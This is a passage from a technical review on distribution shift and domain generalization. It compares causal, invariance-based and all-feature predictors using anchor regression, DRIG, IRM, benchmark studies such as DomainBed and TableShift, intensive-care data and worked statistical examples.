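This also helps to explain why V-REx, the penalty on differences in risk, dropped the load when one hospital's care was less consistent. DRIG shifts in the same direction in that case, giving the marker a weight of 0.89 at γ = 5, because it extrapolates the differences between the training hospitals. The shift is sensible if the next hospital's care is even less consistent, since the load is then only weakly related to severity and the marker still tracks it. If the next hospital has a new assay instead, the shift makes predictions worse.

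*Causality-oriented robustness* tests DRIG on human cells in which experimenters had disrupted single genes. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data came from 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments, each with one of these ten genes disrupted. The test environments had other genes disrupted. DRIG's worst-case error fell as γ rose and was generally lower than anchor regression's. However, the test environments were the 50, out of hundreds, on which least squares trained on undisturbed cells did worst, which favours any method built for large shifts. DRIG also predicted heart rates in intensive care better than anchor regression did, but that test had only 67 patients.

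### A separate penalty for each feature

Gu and colleagues, who proved that finding invariant features is NP-hard in general, propose a penalty that avoids most of the search. After scaling every feature to variance 1 in the pooled data, they minimise

½ × average of Rₑ(β) over the environments + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

The weight wⱼ measures how much predictions from feature j vary between environments. In the simplest version, the analyst predicts the outcome from feature j alone, once with a separate regression for each environment and once with a single regression pooled across all environments. The weight is the root mean square difference between the two predictions.

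For the two hospitals with different assays, the slope of severity on load is 1 in both, so the load's weight is 0. The slope on the marker is 2/3 in one hospital, 1/3 in the other and 4/9 in the pooled data, which gives a weight of 1/3. On the original scale, the marker's coefficient is then

(2/7)(1 − γ/√2)

until it reaches zero. It starts at the pooled value of 0.29, falls to half of that at γ = 0.71, and is exactly zero from γ = 1.41 onwards. The load's coefficient rises to 1 over the same range. The solution therefore moves smoothly from the pooled predictor to the causal one and arrives there at a finite γ, whereas anchor regression and DRIG only approach their limits.

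The simplest version can go wrong when the causes are correlated, because the slope on one cause then also reflects the others and may vary between environments. For each feature j, the general version considers every set of at most k features that contains j and uses the set whose predictions vary least. With 40 features and k = 2, there are 820 sets to check in total, instead of more than a trillion. Gu and colleagues prove that a large enough γ gives exactly the causal coefficients if each cause belongs to an invariant set of at most k features and the identification condition of Fan and colleagues also holds. If a cause belongs to no such set, the method penalises it along with the unreliable features.

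They compared the methods on two kinds of data, using a separate environment to choose each method's settings. In the first, they predicted the daily returns of two property companies' shares from the other shares' returns that day and all shares' returns the day before. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. In the worst test period, their method explained on average 13% of the variation in one company's returns and 5% in the other's. Anchor regression and DRIG did worse than a constant prediction of zero for both companies.

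The second task was to predict four climate variables in 2020 after training on data from 1950 and 2000. Their method's squared error was 2.5% to 4% lower than that of the lasso, a standard regression method that shrinks coefficients. Anchor regression improved on the lasso by less than 1%, and DRIG did slightly worse than the lasso on all four variables.

### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of anchor regression so far, in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. The databases differ in their equipment, treatment policies and patients. The researchers tested on each of six databases using models trained on the other five. They used the remaining three only for testing, because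 they expected these to differ most: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's records of patients with suspected infections.

The models predicted the level of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, 24 hours ahead and the level of lactate, a sign of poor circulation, four hours ahead. They also predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within eight. The anchor was the database a patient came from.

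Since linear models may miss interactions between clinical measurements, Londschien and colleagues also developed a non-linear version, anchor boosting. Ordinary boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Anchor boosting does the same with the anchor penalty included in the loss. The robustness theorem doesn't cover anchor boosting, but its trees provide a practical safeguard by predicting constant values outside the range of the training data, where a linear model would extrapolate without limit.

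For creatinine, anchor boosting with a suitable γ reduced the squared error by around 1% on four of the databases, including the Chicago one, and by around 3% on the children's hospital database. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital's. For acute kidney injury, a standard accuracy score for rare events improved by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital's. Results for lactate and circulatory failure were similar but less uniform, and on some databases the penalty did not help.

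Percentages like these are hard to judge, so Londschien and colleagues converted them into numbers of patients. For each database, they trained ordinary models on growing samples of its own patients, starting with 25, and repeated this 20 times. They found the sample size at which the typical local model predicted as well as the model trained elsewhere. If matching the model trained elsewhere takes 1,000 local patients when that model has no penalty and 2,000 when it has one, the penalty is worth 1,000 patients.

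On this scale, some small percentage gains were large. On an older database from a Boston hospital, anchor boosting roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the model from elsewhere. Linear anchor regression did the same on three other databases, including a collection from 207 American hospitals where the gain in squared error was small. A model trained on thousands of patients improves slowly as more are added, so even a 1% gain requires many more. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to match the model from elsewhere, with or without the penalty.

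### Choosing γ

These gains depend on γ, and choosing it well requires data from the hospital that the analyst hasn't seen. The theory suggests setting γ to the expected size of the new shift, relative to those in training. If all variables are normally distributed, the γ that minimises a given percentile of the risk across anchor values is the same percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, or 3.84 for the 95th percentile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on this rule with real data. They recommend holding out some anchor values, such as whole days, and picking the γ that gives the lowest chosen percentile of error on them. A follow-up, *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026), adapts the method to shifts that seldom occur.

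Londschien and colleagues held out one training database at a time and chose the γ with the lowest average error. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six core databases but too small for the three most different ones. The training databases resemble one another more than they resemble a children's hospital, so testing on them can't establish how much protection against distribution shift a model needs there.

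Choosing by the worst held-out database instead of the average has another problem. Some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to any shift, so the worst result may come from the one with the noisiest outcomes. The theorem rules this out by assuming equal noise everywhere, but the intensive-care data clearly violate that assumption.

Knowing the size of the shift in advance isn't enough to choose γ either. The linear models also had an ordinary penalty on large coefficients, and when the researchers made it ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. They don't know why. The two penalties may partly have the same effect, in which case some of the benefit of anchor regression has little to do with causal structure.

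The experiments with other anchors raise the same doubt. Londschien and colleagues also tried patient identity and diagnosis codes as anchors. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient, which violates the assumption that no other variable influences the anchor. For lactate, linear anchor regression could still improve predictions on three databases, including the children's hospital, whichever anchor they used. They conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which is useful for analysts who have no ideal anchor. But if an anchor that violates the assumptions works about as well as one that satisfies them, the theory may not explain the improvement.

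### When local patients are available

A hospital with some records of its own can avoid part of this difficulty. Londschien and colleagues compared three options as the number of local patients grows: using the model from elsewhere unchanged, refitting it to local patients, and training a new model on local patients alone. To refit a linear model, they added a penalty for moving the coefficients away from their old values. For boosted trees, they kept the structure of each tree and moved its predicted values part of the way towards those that fit the local patients. They also used local data to choose γ and the strength of the refitting.

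Which option predicted best depended on the number of local patients. With very few, refitting added more noise than information, so the unchanged model was best. With more patients, refitting was best. Once the hospital had enough patients, it was best to ignore the outside data and use only its own.

The boundaries depend on the task and on how unusual the hospital is. For five of the six core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had data from roughly 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. For predicting creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, all the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

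## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

The intensive-care study found modest gains from anchor regression, but most other comparisons on real data have found no benefit from causal methods. The first large comparisons used images. By 2020, researchers had spent about a decade proposing methods for predicting in unseen environments, but their results were hard to compare because each team picked its own data sets, networks and way of choosing settings.

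### Images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, under the same conditions. Its software, DomainBed, covers seven image collections, each with several environments. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each network on all but one of a collection's environments and tested it on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

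No method reliably beat ERM. On PACS, ERM's accuracy in the unseen style averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite. ERM also beat the best earlier results on three other collections, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. These comparisons favour ERM, because they used a larger network than most earlier teams. But all the methods within DomainBed used the same networks, and the specialised ones still had no consistent advantage. The version published in 2021 covered 14 methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from it that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent testing.

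Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule assumes something about how the new environment relates to the old ones. Choosing by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments assumes the new environment resembles them. Leaving out one training environment at a time assumes the old and new environments come from the same population. Choosing by accuracy in the test environment, as in IRM's original Colored MNIST experiment, avoids both assumptions but uses data that a real user wouldn't have.

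Medical data gave similar results. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), no method consistently beat ERM on chest X-rays from a source left out of training, and many did significantly worse. On intensive-care records, ERM did as well in the unseen region as models trained on that region's own data, so there was little shift to protect against. In that setting, a strong invariance penalty significantly reduced accuracy.

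These results are several years old, but IRM has not overtaken ERM since. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), its accuracy was within half a point of ERM's on each of three DomainBed collections. The paper's own causal method gained about two to four points on these collections. However, the experiment kept most of the network fixed to isolate the effect of the training objective. ERM's accuracy on PACS was only 62.2% in this setup, far below the 85.7% in DomainBed, so the gain may not carry over to networks trained in full.

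CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, accurately classifies the pictures in the standard collections without being trained on those collections. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) takes this as a sign that the tests are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar pictures were in the pretraining data. Sketches, for example, aren't a new environment for a model that has already seen sketches, so CLIP's high scores don't show whether it relies on stable features.

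### Sixteen prediction tasks

Tabular data allow a more direct test, because each column has a meaning and people can judge whether it is a cause. In 2023, Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt published TableShift, a collection of tabular prediction tasks with natural shifts. According to Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), specialised methods had no systematic advantage over ERM on TableShift either. Nastl and Hardt took 14 of its tasks, added two others, and compared sets of features as well as methods.

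The researchers sorted the features of each task using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. A feature counted as anticausal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

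For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal. The table gives the number of features for this task and four others, and the counts of arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Outcome | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
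|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | racial groups not in training | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | people without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, including tree ensembles, neural networks and causal methods such as IRM. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among those settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

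Using all the features gave the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training and new environments in all 16 tasks. The arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. In the new environment, accuracy differed between feature sets by roughly 20 percentage points for income but about one for diabetes.

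Nastl and Hardt also measured how far accuracy fell between the training and new environments, since a causal predictor might be more stable even if it is less accurate. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features in one task, predicting death in hospital, but only because the model predicted the more common outcome. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell about as much with the arguably causal features as with all features.

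Five tasks had anticausal features. Predictors that used only these features were no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Methods designed to find stable features didn't help. IRM, risk extrapolation and similar methods did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them. Invariant causal prediction returned causal parents of the target in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, returned parents in four of 14 tasks. One of the parents it returned for unemployment was the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an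 effect of unemployment than a cause.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Using all the features still worked best except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. There, some subsets did better at new schools, and all of those subsets left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding.

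The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception doesn't favour causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the exception. It may have occurred because the new schools practised different skills, so the model had to extrapolate.

More recent comparisons of linear methods agree with these findings. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) reused the Washington bicycle data, treating each of 730 days as an environment and holding out five blocks of days in turn. Invariant causal prediction returned no features for any block, so it predicted the same number of rentals for every hour, with a mean squared error of 47.4. Least squares and anchor regression both had an error of 35.1, because Zuo and Wang chose γ by average error, not by error on the worst days, and always got γ = 1, which makes anchor regression the same as ordinary least squares.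 On census records from 51 states and territories, anchor regression's error in predicting income was 0.2% lower than that of least squares, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states.

### How good were the causal feature sets?

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and that anyone who recommends causal methods for prediction should produce real data sets on which they succeed. Their simulations confirmed that causal predictors are the most accurate in a new environment only after a strong shift. They add that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

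Nastl and Hardt describe their causal feature sets as approximations to the true parents, and some of the approximations are rough. For predicting death in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, none of which records how ill the patient is. Testing a predictor that lacks the most important parents provides little evidence about the worst-case argument, which requires all of them. It does show what happens when an analyst keeps only the features that are certain to be causes.

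The arguably causal features are probably closer to a complete set, but in some tasks they include nearly all the features, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis and 42 of 46 for hospital readmission. These comparisons can hardly show whether leaving out non-causes helps. Predicting death in hospital is a better test because more than 80% of the features fall outside the arguably causal set, but leaving them out still did not improve accuracy.

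Some of the environments also violate the assumptions behind causal predictors' guarantees. The blood-pressure task trains on people of lower weight and tests on people who are overweight or obese, and weight is a plausible cause of high blood pressure. A causal predictor has no guarantee here, because the model has to extrapolate beyond its training range if the records include weight, and the distribution of an unrecorded cause has changed if they don't.

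These objections weaken the study as a test of the theory, but much less as a guide to practice. An analyst with a similar table would also be unsure which features are causes and would have the same missing causal parents, and in these tasks using every feature was the better choice.

### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that causal methods protect against. Their test looks for a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers train many models on the same environments and compare each model's accuracy there with its accuracy in the new environment. The pattern holds if, for some number a and a small ε, every model f satisfies

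|Φ⁻¹(training accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

"Training accuracy" here means accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a is positive, models that do better in the training environments also do better in the new one.

A feature that helps prediction in training but hurts it in the new environment should disrupt accuracy on the line, because models that rely on it more will be more accurate in training but less accurate after the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose such reliance, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts don't expose this reliance.

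The four-feature example shows the same effect, measured by risk instead of accuracy. At t = 1, the predictors rank as they do in training, with all features best and the causes alone worst, so using all features would score best on a benchmark with this shift. At t = 4, using all features is the worst choice, and only a benchmark with this larger shift would show the benefit of dropping X₃.

Most of the leading data sets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited show accuracy on the line, including many in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Colored MNIST is an exception because it was built so that the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) had already reported that benchmarks with such a reversal lack a strong positive correlation between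 in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

For the test to be hard, the reversal must also be absent from training. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the typical level when the added environment had the usual link between colours and labels, but the gap was much smaller when that link was reversed, because the networks could learn from the training data that colour is unreliable.

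Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after making the diagnosis, so a model can learn to look for the tube. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that such a model could miss the condition in patients without a tube. The benchmark won't reveal this failure if the test hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better tests.

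Average accuracy can also hide harmful shifts within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data for groups of examples on which models with better training accuracy do worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set, chose examples to minimize the correlation between training accuracy and accuracy on those examples, and checked the result on models not used in the selection. The table shows the largest groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

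| Data set | Test examples | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays and −0.60 in the selected group. Some negative correlation is unsurprising because the researchers picked examples for this property, but neither random groups nor the hardest examples showed the same reversal. The selected group and the full set also had almost the same proportion of healthy X-rays (39% and 38%), so the search hadn't simply separated the sick from the healthy.

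This is good evidence that a model can improve on average while getting worse for many patients. The experiment didn't include a causal predictor, so it provides no evidence that one would do better for those patients.

The argument about misspecified benchmarks has a similar limit. A benchmark with a reversed correlation measures how well a method performs under a harmful shift, but not how often such shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt's tasks give better evidence of how often they occur, although 16 public data sets are a small sample. At least two of their tasks also contained a real disturbance, since models using only the anticausal features did extremely badly in the new environment. Adding those features to the causes still improved accuracy.

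### Pneumonia, record systems and wind tunnels

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases where causal reasoning may help. One began in the 1990s, when Gregory Cooper and colleagues used data from 78 American hospitals to look for pneumonia patients at such low risk of death that doctors could treat them at home. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on these records could recommend sending home patients who also had asthma. The hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients, and they would not get that care at home.

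Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 10% of those without it die in hospital, but 20% of those with asthma would die without intensive care. The 6% is correct for patients treated in the hospital but far too low for deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home. Restricting the model to causes would not solve the problem, because asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia and would stay in the model. The model is missing another parent of the outcome, treatment, which depends on asthma in the hospital but not at home. Solving the problem requires an estimate of the death rate without intensive care.

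Caruana and colleagues used the case to argue for models that people can read, and Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria later used it to argue for causal models. Either approach could have revealed the danger. The case shows how relying on a model could lead to a harmful decision, but it includes no test in which a causal predictor outperformed an ordinary one.

In 2019, Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, which altered how it recorded many measurements, and models trained on the raw entries became much less accurate. Models remained accurate if they used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different records of the same bodily quantity.

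Nastl and Hardt say that this may support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. It is stronger evidence for the premise about measurement. Once someone has matched the entries, a blood pressure reading means the same thing in both systems, whether blood pressure is a cause or an effect of the outcome. The grouping helped because it undid a known change in recording, and it did so without discarding the non-causes. Ploddi and colleagues also list coding changes between record systems as a cause of distribution shift.

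Nobody knows the full causal graph for any of these data sets, so a failure may come from the method or from a wrong assumption about the data. To remove this uncertainty, Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built the Causal Chambers, two computer-controlled devices whose physics is simple enough for the builders to know which variables affect which. One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and the other is a light tunnel with lamps, polarising filters and light sensors. An experimenter can create environments with known interventions by changing a fan's speed or a lamp's brightness. If a causal predictor fails there even though all four premises hold, the cause is the method or the sample size, not a missing parent or an unnoticed change in the outcome's mechanism.

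## Why does using every feature so often win?

On public benchmarks, models that use every feature usually predict at least as well in new environments as models that use only causes. This may be because the data lack important causes, the shifts are mild, every mechanism shifts a little, the outcome's own mechanism changes, or broad training data already make ordinary models robust. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same data set, but they call for different remedies. For example, if causes are missing, it helps to record them, but if the shifts have only been mild so far, a model that uses every feature may fail when a larger one comes.

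### Stand-ins for missing causes

In an example by Zuo and Wang, the outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the records contain only C₂. They also contain X, which responds to both causes and has no effect on Y:

Y := C₁ + C₂ + U

X := C₁ − C₂ + V

Here C₁, C₂, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor is C₂. Its error is C₁ + U, so its risk is 2. But C₂ + X equals C₁ + V, which is a noisy reading of the missing cause. The cause and the noise vary equally, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the reading, and the best predictor from both features is

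C₂ + (C₂ + X)/2

Its error is U + (C₁ − V)/2, which has variance 1.5, so the proxy removes a quarter of the risk. The table gives the risks in new environments for predictors fitted without any shift.

| Change in the new environment | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance δ² in C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance δ² in X | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| Average of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

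Extra noise in X makes the proxy harmful once δ exceeds √2, or about 1.41. But if the missing cause shifts, the proxy becomes more useful, because it captures half of the change while the causal predictor captures none of it. At δ = 2, the risk is 6 for the causal predictor and 2.5 with the proxy. The equation for Y is the same in every row, so modularity holds throughout. The causal predictor loses its guarantee because one of Y's parents is missing and that parent's distribution has changed.

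If this explains the benchmarks, non-causes should become less useful as the records cover more of the causes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies that fit this prediction. It uses Nastl and Hardt's sorting of the features and averages over eight tabular tasks from TableShift. In the new environment, boosted trees were right in 69.9% of cases with only the features that are certain to be causes, 76.7% after adding the arguably causal ones, and 77.0% with all features. For a neural network, going from the arguably causal features to all features lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from features that may well be causes, and the clear non-causes added little.

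Reddy and colleagues also tried to show directly that hidden common causes shift between these environments, by estimating how much information the environment gives about the outcome among cases with the same features. For an outcome with two values, this quantity cannot exceed one bit, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so those seven can't be right. Even correct estimates would not show that hidden causes shift, because a hospital with a new assay and more variable loads would show the same kinds of change without any hidden cause.

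### Deciding when to trust a proxy

Since the value of a proxy depends on the shift, Zuo and Wang propose choosing the features separately for each environment. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, needs features from the new environment but no outcomes. It has four steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations, and measure every predictor's risk there.
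3. Learn a rule that takes a summary and picks the predictor with the lowest expected risk.
4. Compute the same summary in the new environment and apply the rule.

In the example, extra noise in X raises the variance of X but not that of C₂. Extra noise in C₂ raises both variances by the same amount. With the predictors above, the best rule is to drop X when its variance exceeds that of C₂ by more than 4.

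Zuo and Wang simulated this with training environments that contained shifts. Pooling these environments changes the fitted coefficients, so the errors differ from those in the table. Across 60 new environments, the average error was 3.38 for C₂ alone, 2.29 with the proxy and 2.11 for the adaptive method. When no training environment contained a shift, the adaptive method did no better than always keeping the proxy, because the training data included no cases where the proxy failed.

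On the Washington bicycle data, the adaptive method's error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares. All four features are weather measurements that plausibly affect rentals, so the gain is little evidence about proxies. A rival method that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather summary had an error of 30.4. On census incomes, the adaptive method's error was only 0.4% lower than that of least squares. The rival method did about as well there when it learned its own summary. With a fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states.

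No rule of this kind can handle every shift. Suppose that extra noise of variance 4 enters either C₁ or X. In both cases the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and nothing else about the distribution of the recorded features changes. If the noise is in C₁, the risk is 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so the analyst should keep X. If the noise is in X, the risk is 2 without X and 2.5 with it, so the analyst should drop X. Because the recorded features have the same distribution in both cases, the analyst needs outcomes or outside knowledge to tell which case it is.

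### Mild shifts and reweighting

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation. If all environments are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in every other. An analyst should then use all the features to approximate that classifier as closely as possible. They add that boosted trees and random forests often come close to it on tables with relatively few features.

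The argument works only if the weights depend on the features alone. Let p be the distribution in the old environment and q that in the new one, and suppose

q(x, y) = w(x) p(x, y), with w(x) > 0

where x stands for all the features the classifier uses. The weight cancels when we condition on x, so q(y | x) = p(y | x) and the best prediction at each x stays the same. If the weight may also depend on the outcome, the conclusion fails. The label shift in the earlier medical-test example was a positive reweighting too, but it changed the chance of disease after a positive result.

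Classification needs only the weaker condition that the more probable class at each x stays the more probable one. If 90% of patients with certain features are sick, the ratio of healthy to sick patients among them would have to grow more than ninefold to change the best prediction. If 55% are sick, a 1.3-fold increase is enough. It therefore takes a larger shift to change the best classifier where the features separate the classes well, which is another reason to use informative features whatever their causal role.

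Reweighting can also raise the risk of a causal predictor without changing that of the full-feature predictor. Suppose a specialist hospital receives patients from the original hospital mainly because their marker readings are high, with weights proportional to e^x₂, while the assay and treatments stay the same. Average load then rises by 1, average severity by 2 and the average marker reading by 3, but the variances and covariances don't change. The full-feature predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 still has a risk of 1/2. The risk of predicting from the load alone rises from 1 to 2, because the referred patients are sicker on average than patients with the same load at the original hospital.

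Some benchmark tasks, such as the blood-pressure one, do not meet the condition that weights be positive. If body weight is among the features, reweighting the lighter people in the training data cannot produce the heavier people in the test data.

Differences between environments that remain after adjusting for the features would be evidence against this explanation, and such differences are common in experiments on people. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. It used each site's data to predict an interval for the result at another site. Intervals that adjusted only for recorded features, such as age, gender and political ideology, failed to contain the actual result too often. The paper also cites welfare-to-work experiments in which recorded features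 explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. These studies concern average effects, not the predictions of a flexible model with many features, but they make it doubtful that reweighting is the full explanation.

### Many small shifts at once

Invariance methods look for a part of the system that has not changed, so they have nothing to find if every part has changed slightly. This possibility contradicts the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) model it in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*. They divide all possible cases into m small bins of equal probability and multiply the probability of each bin by its own random positive weight. They then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

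The weights largely cancel when one averages over many bins, so the average of any quantity moves by a small, roughly normal amount. The variance of that movement is τ times the variance of the quantity itself, where

τ = Var(W) / (m × E[W]²)

and W is the random weight of a bin. The same τ applies to every quantity, whether a cause, an effect or a product of the two. The relation between features and outcome moves as well. Within a group of cases, the variance of the shift in the average outcome is

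τ × (variance of the outcome in the group) / (share of cases in the group)

Suppose τ = 0.001 and a tenth of the patients have similar loads. If severity has a variance of about 1 among them, their average severity would typically differ from the original hospital's by √(0.001/0.1) = 0.1.

A shift of this kind resembles the sampling error in a study of 1/τ patients, here 1,000, except that recording more patients at the same hospital does not reduce it. A linear predictor fitted in the shifted hospital therefore has roughly the same extra error as one fitted to a sample of that size, which is the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by 1,000. For the original patients, this extra error is about 0.001, whether the predictor uses the load alone or both the load and the marker. Including the marker still halves the total error, so there is no reason to drop it. Dropping features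 can help if the shifts are strong or the table has hundreds of weak features, but then the weak features are the ones to drop, regardless of their causal role.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler support the model with data on gene activity from 450 donors in 44 tissues, treating each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they compared how strongly the two genes vary together in different tissues. Measured relative to one brain tissue, the differences were roughly normally distributed, as the model predicts. If only a few mechanisms differed between tissues, most gene pairs should show little difference and a few should show a large one. For some pairs of tissues, the differences were also correlated, which correlated weights in the model would produce. However, different tissues are not one system changed by many small accidents, so it is unclear how far this pattern applies to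 differences between hospitals or years.

They also predicted incomes in other American states from Californian records, gradually adding records from Puerto Rico. The added records raised the error even when they weighted each person by their features, which is hard to explain if only the features' distribution differs. The error stayed low when they gave every record from the same source the same weight, choosing the weights so that the mix of occupations matched the target state's.

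The psychology experiments also support this. After putting the two kinds of shift on a common scale, Jin and colleagues found that the unexplained shift was often smaller than the shift in the recorded features. Using the feature shift to bound the unexplained shift gave reliable intervals that were much shorter than worst-case ones. They limit this finding to settings where people try to repeat the same procedure. If one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people, the difference does not come from many small random changes. In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) had earlier studied a mixed case, in which the features may shift in any way and many small random shocks alter the relation between features and outcome.

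Large samples from several environments could help show whether shifts are sparse or dense. Under sparse shifts, some mechanisms differ clearly between environments, while others stay identical to within sampling error however large the samples are. Under dense shifts, every mechanism shows a difference once the samples are large enough. A test of invariance then rejects every feature set, including the true parents, and invariant causal prediction returns nothing. That has been a common result on real data, though missing causes can also produce it.

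### When the outcome's mechanism changes

States set different rules for who can receive food stamps, so households with the same income and size may qualify in one state and not in another. As a result, no set of features has an invariant relationship with food stamp receipt across states. This violates the first premise of the argument for causal predictors. It may also give effects of the outcome an advantage as predictors, because they respond to the outcome regardless of how it came about.

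In the patient example, a new treatment that lowers everyone's severity by 2 raises the risk of the load-only predictor from 1 to 5. The risk of the full-feature predictor rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, because the marker falls along with severity and corrects half of the mistake, leaving an error of (V − W − 2)/2. If care instead becomes less consistent, so that V has a variance of 4, the risk is 4 for the load-only predictor and 1.25 for the full-feature predictor.

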